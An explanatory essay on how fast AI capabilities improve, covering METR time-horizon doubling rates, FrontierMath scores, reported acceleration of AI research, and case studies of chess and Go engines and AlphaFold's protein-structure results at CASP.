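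From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR (2026) found the same long-run figure after enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026. But recent progress has been faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for the first part of 2025, with no very large jumps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026.

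| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In March 2025, the best public models could complete tasks about an hour long. In November 2026, they could complete tasks up to 27 hours long, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The chain formula translates this growth into success on a fixed piece of work. If mistakes are equally likely at every moment, a system with horizon *h* completes a task of length *T* with probability

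$$S = 2^{-T/h}$$

If a project takes a person 40 hours, a system with a 5-hour horizon completes it 0.4 percent of the time. As the horizon doubles to 10, 20 and 40 hours, the success rate rises to 6, 25 and 50 percent. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI goes from almost always failing to succeeding half the time in about eleven months. At the older rate of 196 days per doubling, it would take about nineteen months.

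Other analyses support the trend more strongly than they support the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Estimates of the horizons also became less certain as models approached the limits of the old task set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar rate of growth on a separate set of machine-learning problems, where the horizon doubled every 4.8 months between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

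Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability directly, without converting it into human working time. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the points on METR's chart, which shows horizons on a logarithmic scale. This supports the difficulty model's assumption that progress is fairly even, at least on software tasks and for models released up to spring 2026.

Time horizons are a weaker guide to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI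 and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google.

A gap of that size would delay a crossing but might not make it more gradual. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach a given length about 18 months later than projected. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the projections. If he is right, the delay would lengthen and the change would be more gradual.

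### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, shows how fast a test score can rise. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suited to a mathematician early in a research career, and Tier 4 is harder. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026.

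The difficulty model can explain this rise without any acceleration. If the problems' difficulties follow a normal distribution, a score of 5 percent puts AI 1.6 standard deviations below the average problem, and 97.6 percent puts it 2.0 above. That is a gain of 3.6 standard deviations in 14 months, or one roughly every four months. At a steady pace, AI would have taken about six months to go from 5 percent to 50. But any model of rising capability can fit two scores, and the revision means these two aren't strictly comparable. The scores are consistent with steady progress but don't prove that it produced the rise.

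Tier 4 problems have known answers, so solving them all would add no new results to mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project also has a separate set of open problems, which began with 14 that no person or AI was known to have solved. Each has a program that can check proposed solutions. In Epoch AI's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known solutions. They showed little promise on the open problems, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. Capability was rising quickly while the number of new results from this set stayed at zero, as expected when partial success doesn't count. Within months, an OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture, which was not part of that trial.

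The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed how long the best-suited person would need for an even chance of solving each one. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Ten years is about 520 times as long as one week, or nine doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take about 32 months. On that crude estimate, AI would solve such problems gradually over nearly three years. The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may change on longer tasks.

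### Has AI itself sped up?

AI capability has also accelerated, so steady progress can't fully explain recent changes. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores on four metrics, checked how well each predicted later scores, and found an acceleration on three of the metrics. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance as well as the steeper trend. The three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. The acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

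Some evidence points to a further acceleration since late 2025. METR studied how AI affects research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained more than half of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the faster progress to AI having become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding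 success.

Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that there was a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this by looking only at public models.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and compared the model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the same trend. Some early comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

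Seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But a small lead can matter a great deal if it takes AI past a minimum standard. *5 Takes on Mythos* interprets the model's hacking ability as this kind of threshold effect. *Claude Mythos #3* similarly argues that Mythos was not a trend break after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but did cross a threshold at which its cyber abilities became dangerous.

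The rise in vulnerability disclosures after the release of Mythos Preview is consistent with AI crossing a capability threshold, but spending on the search for vulnerabilities also rose. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models in that search. Epoch AI found it unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library that people had already searched with other AI tools.

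## Learning by self-play: chess and Go

In chess and Go, a sudden jump could mean that programs quickly became stronger or that people quickly learned new strategy. Chess programs gained strength at a fairly steady rate for about sixty years, and neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero departed far from that trend. Go programs began improving much faster in 2015, partly because DeepMind ran them on far more hardware. Professional Go players, whose moves had hardly improved in 66 years, began to play measurably better soon after the programs overtook them.

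### Fifty points a year

If one player's Elo rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. At that rate, each year's best program would score 57 percent against the previous year's best. Grace also cites a 1994 estimate of about 40 points a year since 1960.

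The trend also holds for earlier and later years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to about 1957 and puts it at around 800 points, a beginner's rating, although the evidence for that figure is poor. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, an average gain of 43 points a year over 49 years, and passed Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human at 2,851. By July 2020 the record had risen to 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006.

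IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, nine years before the best program on the Swedish list passed the best human rating. Six games are too few to measure a rating, and AI Impacts notes that the win does not imply that Deep Blue was the better player overall. At a gain of 50 points a year, the best program on the Swedish list would have been rated about 2,450 in 1997. If Deep Blue was about as good as Kasparov, it was some 400 points, or eight years, ahead of programs on ordinary computers.

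Much of that lead came from Deep Blue's hardware, a supercomputer with chips designed for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a recent version of Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, would play at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 desktop computer, but programmers had not yet developed such software. The post estimates that the total gain from better chess algorithms was equivalent to about 100 times more computing power, or ten years.

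The Swedish list shows only one visible jump, equal to four years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts dates it to 2008, a decade after Deep Blue, though another of the group's pages gives 2007 and a bit over five years. Part of the jump came from the association's new computers, which had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. They raised the average program's rating by 120 points, or 2.4 years of ordinary progress. The rest seems to have been real, because two other rating lists that had not changed their computers also rose sharply when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace then found almost no progress up to 2013. The rate from 2006 to 2020 was close to the old 50 points a year, so the jump was mostly progress that would have come later anyway.

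### How AlphaZero learns

Deep Blue and the Stockfish of 2016 had much the same design. Strong players and programmers wrote rules for scoring a position, giving credit for advantages such as extra pieces and a safe king. Each program then used alpha-beta search to look through millions of positions a second, skipping lines of play that could not affect the choice of move.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a program that started with nothing but the rules. They called it AlphaZero, and it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, which means playing against itself and training on the results. The process is a loop:

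1. A neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, **p**, for the possible moves. The other is a number, *v*, that estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters are random at first, so both outputs are worthless.
2. A tree search uses the network to look ahead. It follows many lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that lead to positions with a high *v*, and that the search has not yet tried often. The number of times it visits each move gives a new list of probabilities, **π**.
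3. The program chooses a move from **π** and repeats the search for the other side, until the game ends. The result, *z*, is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to bring *v* closer to *z* and **p** closer to **π**.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

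The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. If the network gave a position +0.2 for one side and that side lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term penalises giving a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term discourages very large parameters.

The loop improves the network because a search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. If the network gives a move a 10 percent chance and the search raises it to 60, training pushes the network towards 60. The next search then starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

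*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published in 2018, reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training and finished training after about 9. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the same games.

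### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In the 2017 match, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The 2018 match was longer and closer to tournament conditions. The time control was three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the engine world championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839.

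These results are one-sided, but the margin is modest on the Elo scale. AlphaZero took 64 percent of the points in the first match and 57 percent in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 52 Elo points. Engines had been gaining 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of the program that had won the engine championship in 2016. Programmers might have closed that gap by ordinary means before the results of the second match were published.

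Elo ratings probably understate AlphaZero's superiority. Silver and colleagues note that draws, which are very common between strong chess programs, compress the scale. Of the 161 games that had a winner, AlphaZero won 96 percent. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish by a large margin. The hardware complicates the comparison, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use.

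Shogi has far fewer draws than chess, and AlphaZero won 91 percent of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program. That is a lead of about 400 rating points, which would be eight years of progress at the rate chess programs were improving, though shogi programs may have been improving faster or slower.

AlphaZero may also have been a jump in generality, since it mastered three games with the same method and network design, while earlier programs that could play many games were comparatively weak. AI Impacts lists this among the arguments for expecting sudden progress in AI, but did not investigate it, and questions whether anyone had cared enough about generality as a metric to work on it.

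DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it affected the programs people use only indirectly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, won the engine championship in 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept its alpha-beta search but added a different kind of neural network, based on an idea from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network replaces the handwritten scoring rules and learns from the program's evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only a small part of the calculation, so the network runs fast on ordinary processors.

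The Computer Chess Index (2026) publishes ratings for successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds of play.

| Version | Released | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3,083 | 3,289 | 3,397 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 (first with a neural network) | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3,409 | 3,556 | 3,563 |
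| 16 | June 2023 | 3,515 | 3,607 | 3,621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

Stockfish 12 gained between 90 and 168 Elo points in under eight months. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives a figure in the middle of that range, and the developers called the gain a jump in strength. At Stockfish's rate of improvement over the previous two years, the same gain would have taken 1.6 years in long games, 3.5 in very long ones and 3.8 in short ones. The jump was about the same size as Rybka's and, like it, well short of ten years of progress.

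Progress did speed up for a while. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, released in 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. On the Computer Chess Index, progress has since slowed to between 8 and 17 points a year from mid-2023 to January 2026, perhaps because nearly perfect players mostly draw. The release notes for Stockfish 18 report a larger gain of up to 46 points over version 17.

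Stockfish has almost certainly been stronger than AlphaZero since about 2020, though the evidence is indirect because the two never played each other again. Stockfish also regained the lead over Leela Chess Zero, which by 2023 was losing in the final of most major engine tournaments. In 2024 Stockfish's developers reported that it had won the main league of the engine championship for the ninth time in a row. The newest version, Stockfish 19, came out in 2026 and is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18. The best human players are far weaker than the top programs. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest human rating AI Impacts lists, and a player with that rating would expect to score about 2 percent of the points against the best program of 2020, if human and computer ratings are comparable.

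### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

Go programs used to improve by about one handicap stone a year, by Grace's estimate. A handicap stone is an extra piece that the weaker player places on the board before the game, and one stone roughly equals one amateur rank. Progress was less even than in chess. In a contest between programs and strong teenagers, the handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then did not change over another three.

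By 2015 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo learned only partly by self-play. It first learned to imitate moves from human games, and its search used some features that people had written by hand.

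In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) examined how much of the improvement came from hardware. AlphaGo's largest version used 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs), far more than any earlier Go program. With one GPU and 48 CPUs, AlphaGo's rating was about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs before it. With the largest set-up, its rating was well over 3,000. Going from 1 GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace had reported a similar gain per doubling for Go programs in 2008.

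Brundage also points out that between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while most of its rivals were built by one or two people or a university group. Those rivals were also improving quickly, as their developers had begun using neural networks. Facebook's program rose two or three ranks in a few months. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake people in about four years, which was one year too early. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the raw trend, but that it isn't clear whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

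These corrections help explain the jump but don't remove it. A sudden increase in spending can cause a real discontinuity, as it may have with nuclear weapons, and a Go player facing AlphaGo had no reason to care how many processors it used. But even without the corrections, a lead of a few years is too small to count as a discontinuity.

Hardware explains less of the improvement in the next major version. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play, had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs during play instead of 48. Most of that improvement must have come from better learning, since the new version used less computing power during games. Training it took a lot of computing power, though, and the longest run lasted 40 days. AlphaZero, which used the same general method, later did as well with less training. It overtook the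 Lee version after 30 hours and won 61 percent of its games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps.

There is therefore a better case for a jump in the strength of Go programs over 2015 to 2017 as a whole than at the match against Lee. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the superhuman level to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. But the group's survey of 38 trends did not include Go, so there is no estimate of the size of any jump in years to compare with the figures for chess.

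### How professional Go changed

To measure the effect on human players, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that people learn most from AI. For every position, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality of the human move is then

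$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human move})$$

with win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52, the professional scores 97.

After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The typical gain was 0.6 percentage points in winning chances per move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains add up, a professional of 2021 would have an advantage of about 18 percentage points over an equally talented player from before AlphaGo. Human players' Elo ratings could fail to show this change at all, because they depend on results between players, and most professionals improved together.

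Play also became more novel. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not in any earlier recorded game. This move had been coming later and later, as expected when the stock of recorded games keeps growing, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. These moves also improved, from 0.61 points below other moves before AlphaGo to 0.09 points below afterwards.

Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have caused some of the improvement, but say that further research is needed to establish this. The direct effect can't be large, because by their definition a game has only one novel move. These moves improved almost twice as much as the others, but they account for only about 3 percent of the total gain over 60 moves. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, if leaving familiar sequences earlier led players into positions where they made better choices.

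Professionals might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar rise in quality.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had recorded before. Quality still rose on moves 21 to 50, where memory is of little use.
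- Players also improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if these had been played just before AlphaGo. Copied moves would then no longer have counted as new, but novelty rose almost exactly as before.

Memorisation may explain part of the change but, given these tests, probably not all of it. A remaining weakness is that KataGo is from the same family of programs that professionals now study. If those programs share a mistaken preference, players who adopt it will seem to improve. This bias is probably small, because the programs beat people so heavily that their judgement is very likely better than human judgement.

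The timing suggests that the players learned from using a Go program themselves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, around the time that Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, became available. AlphaGo had shown that better moves existed, but professionals could study only the games that DeepMind published. With Leela Zero, they could get an evaluation of any position.

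### What chess players learned from AlphaZero

Chess players had had superhuman programs for a decade before AlphaZero, so any new lessons had to come from how it played. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan and was struck by how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". AlphaZero also gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later, while older programs put more weight on counting pieces. This is the opinion of experts whom DeepMind had given access to the games, and nobody had measured playing style beforehand, so we can't tell whether it departed from an earlier trend.

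Human players already knew much of what AlphaZero learned. During training it found the twelve most popular human openings without help. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained simple models to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. Many of the models succeeded, so the researchers could tell when in training and where in the network those concepts appeared. The study shows that a program can rediscover human knowledge by self-play, but it did not test whether people learned anything from the program.

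Lisa Schut and colleagues tested that directly in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas absent from human games that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. With so few players, practice may account for some of the improvement, and solving selected puzzles better does not necessarily mean winning more games.

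The evidence from elite tournaments is more anecdotal. Carlsen called AlphaZero a "hero" in 2019, and AI Impacts cites press comments that one of his strategies that year resembled AlphaZero's play. Counting the openings played before and after 2017 would be a better test, but it would have to separate AlphaZero's influence from that of Leela Chess Zero and the improved Stockfish, which players could use at home.

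The best-measured sudden change in either game is therefore the improvement in how professionals play Go. It can't be meaningfully converted into years of earlier progress, because the quality of play had barely risen since 1950 and the calculation would divide by a rate close to zero. It also looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump, since quality rose over several years as players studied with the new programs. In chess, AlphaZero's style was new to experts, but the programs' strength never jumped by as much as ten years of progress, and no comparable measurement shows a sudden improvement in human play.

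## Learning from stored data: protein structure prediction

A program that predicts protein structures has to learn mostly from laboratory measurements, whereas a Go program can generate its own training games. DeepMind's two AlphaFold programs learned from structures that biologists had collected over about fifty years. The first, in 2018, was less than two years ahead of the recent trend. The second, in 2020, reached an accuracy that a leading researcher had not expected until the end of the decade. Whether the 2020 result counts as a discontinuity depends on which earlier years are used to calculate the trend, because progress had already sped up before DeepMind entered the field.

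### The folding problem and the CASP test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein. A computer can't find the shape by trying every possibility. By a classic estimate, a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so checking ten trillion a second would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years.

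In the early 1990s, several groups reported success at predicting protein shapes from sequences, but some of them may have already known the answers. John Moult and other scientists responded in 1994 with a blind test called CASP (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished. Research teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which.

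CASP's main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. The score is

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where *P*₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A model with 40 percent of its atoms within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. Random models score about 20, and a score of 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. CASP's assessors treat about 90 as equal to an experiment, because experimental structures contain errors too.

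### The rise before DeepMind

Some CASP targets are easy because they have a close relative with a known structure, which a program can use as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable relative with a known structure, so they are the best test of how well a program can predict a new shape.

| Contest | Year | Best results on the hardest targets (GDT_TS) |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1 | 1994 | Essentially random, or about 20 |
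| CASP5–CASP11 | 2002–2014 | Little overall progress, rarely above 40 |
| CASP12 | 2016 | About 40 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | About 60 |
| CASP14 | 2020 | About 87 |
| CASP15–CASP16 | 2022–2024 | Close to the 2020 level |

Progress resumed after a long pause when researchers learned to get information about a protein's shape from the sequences of related proteins. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 of a protein touches a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, which suggests they touch.

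Scientists had wanted to use this signal since the first CASP, but they compared only two positions at a time. If position 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 150, then 12 and 150 will also vary together, although they may be far apart in the folded protein. From about 2010, a statistical method called direct coupling analysis considered all the pairs at once and could separate real contacts from these indirect correlations. Neural networks then made the predictions much more accurate. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, 26.7 percent of the best program's most confident predictions of contact between distant parts of the chain were correct at CASP11, and 74.4 percent were correct at CASP13.

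Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who has competed in CASP, reports in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that structure prediction scores had been flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012. They barely moved at CASP11, because most of the hard targets had too few related sequences, and then rose clearly at CASP12. Academic groups had therefore already broken the trend two years before DeepMind competed.

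### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind's first program, AlphaFold, extended the same approach. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold predicted the probability of every possible distance between them, as Jinbo Xu's academic group was also learning to do. It then turned these probabilities into a score for any trial shape. In simplified form,

$$V = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{p_{ij}(d_{ij})}{q_{ij}(d_{ij})}$$

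where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids *i* and *j* in the trial shape, *p* is the probability that the network gives to that distance, and *q* is the probability expected without information about this particular protein. A low *V* means that the shape agrees with the predicted distances. AlphaFold adjusted the shape step by step to make *V*, together with a standard physics term, as low as possible.

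AlQuraishi measured progress in units of "one CASP", the average gain per contest between CASP10 and CASP12. AlphaFold gained about 1.8 CASPs, 0.8 more than the trend. Contests are two years apart, so the extra gain equals about 1.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, gained almost exactly one CASP.

AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely heavily on this estimate, because the baseline covers only two rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies. Progress over those rounds was also uneven. If nearly all the baseline gain came at CASP12, that contest brought almost two contests' worth of average progress, about as much as AlphaFold did. AlQuraishi judged the two advances about equal in absolute size, though the earlier one received little press coverage.

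The lead appears to have been short. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found that by 2020 other groups' automatic servers performed about as well as the best entries of 2018.

### AlphaFold2 in 2020

At CASP14, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets. DeepMind reported a median of about 87 for the hardest category. The lower figure is the right one to compare with the 2018 score of about 60, because earlier programs could already score around 90 on the easiest targets.

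The number of years of progress that the advance represents varies greatly with the trend used for comparison. The table below uses rounded scores on the hardest targets of 20 in 1994, 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. In the middle row, AlphaFold's 20-point gain equals 1.8 CASPs of progress, so one CASP is about 11 points, or 5.6 points a year.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold2, 2020 |
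|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2016 | 0.9 | 20 years | 28 years |
| CASP10 to CASP12 | 5.6 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 2016 to 2018, including AlphaFold | 10 | – | 0.7 years |

AlphaFold and AlphaFold2 are both discontinuities relative to the long trend, but neither is relative to the recent one. An error of a few points in the rounded scores could raise the 2.9 years to nearly 5, but not to 10. AI Impacts accepts a faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. CASP12 was the first clear surprise and CASP13 the second, so under this rule the slow trend would still apply to AlphaFold in 2018 but not to AlphaFold2 in 2020. Oddly, the less impressive program would then count as the larger jump.

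AlQuraishi reached the opposite conclusion, that AlphaFold was within the usual range of academic progress and AlphaFold2 was far outside it. The recent trend supports the claim about AlphaFold, but it can't properly test the claim about AlphaFold2 because scores can't exceed 100. The trend predicted a score of about 71 for 2020, so even a perfect score would have been only about five years early. AlexNet's error rate in image recognition had the same problem.

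The improvement is easier to see when error is measured in ångströms. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), AlQuraishi recalls expecting a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022. AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 ångströms in 2020, which AlQuraishi had not expected before the end of the decade. It was therefore nearly ten years early, though this is based on one expert's expectation rather than a measured trend. AlQuraishi had also written in 2018 that average scores might reach about 85 by 2022 if the trend, with AlphaFold included, continued. By that projection, AlphaFold2 was only two years early.

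AlphaFold2 differed most from its predecessors in how often it met the standard for replacing an experiment. A 27-point gain that ended at a score of 60 would have mattered much less to biologists. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the 96 targets had a model scoring above 90. On the hardest targets, 30 percent of the best models scored above 90, and 75 percent scored at least 80. Another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

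Lupas and colleagues, who were CASP14 assessors, also had a test that no one could have passed by cheating. For almost ten years, their laboratory had been unable to work out the structure of a microbe's receptor protein from its X-ray measurements. With AlphaFold2's model as a starting point, they solved the structure readily. The next-best teams' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to serve the same purpose.

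### From related sequences to coordinates

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaFold2's method in July 2021. It works as follows:

1. The program searches databases for sequences related to the target and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. It can also use related proteins of known structure, but it performs nearly as well without them.
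2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry is a list of numbers that will come to represent how those two positions relate in space.
3. A neural network called the Evoformer updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. Columns that vary together in the first table change the matching entries in the second. The second table in turn affects which parts of the first the network gives most weight to.
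4. Within each block, the network also compares pairs that share a position. Real distances must satisfy $d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$, so if position 12 is 5 ångströms from 80, and 80 is 6 from 150, then 12 and 150 are at most 11 apart. The design doesn't enforce this rule, but it makes consistent distances easier to learn.
5. A second network treats each amino acid as a small rigid object with a position and a direction. All of them start at the same point, and eight rounds of adjustment move and turn them into place. The network also predicts the angles that fix the remaining atoms.
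6. The program feeds its results back into the earlier steps, usually three times, to refine them. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

In the 2018 program, a network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure then used them to build the shape. In AlphaFold2, training adjusts all the steps together to reduce errors in the final coordinates. If a change in how the network processes the sequences improves the final shape, training can make that change directly.

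### What made the change sudden

The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been adding to since the 1970s. DeepMind put the number at about 170,000, while Hill and Stein count around 150,000 unique structures. At $100,000 each, 150,000 structures would cost $15 billion to produce. AlphaFold2 also trained on about 350,000 of its own more confident predictions, a method loosely similar to self-play, but it had to train on the real structures first.

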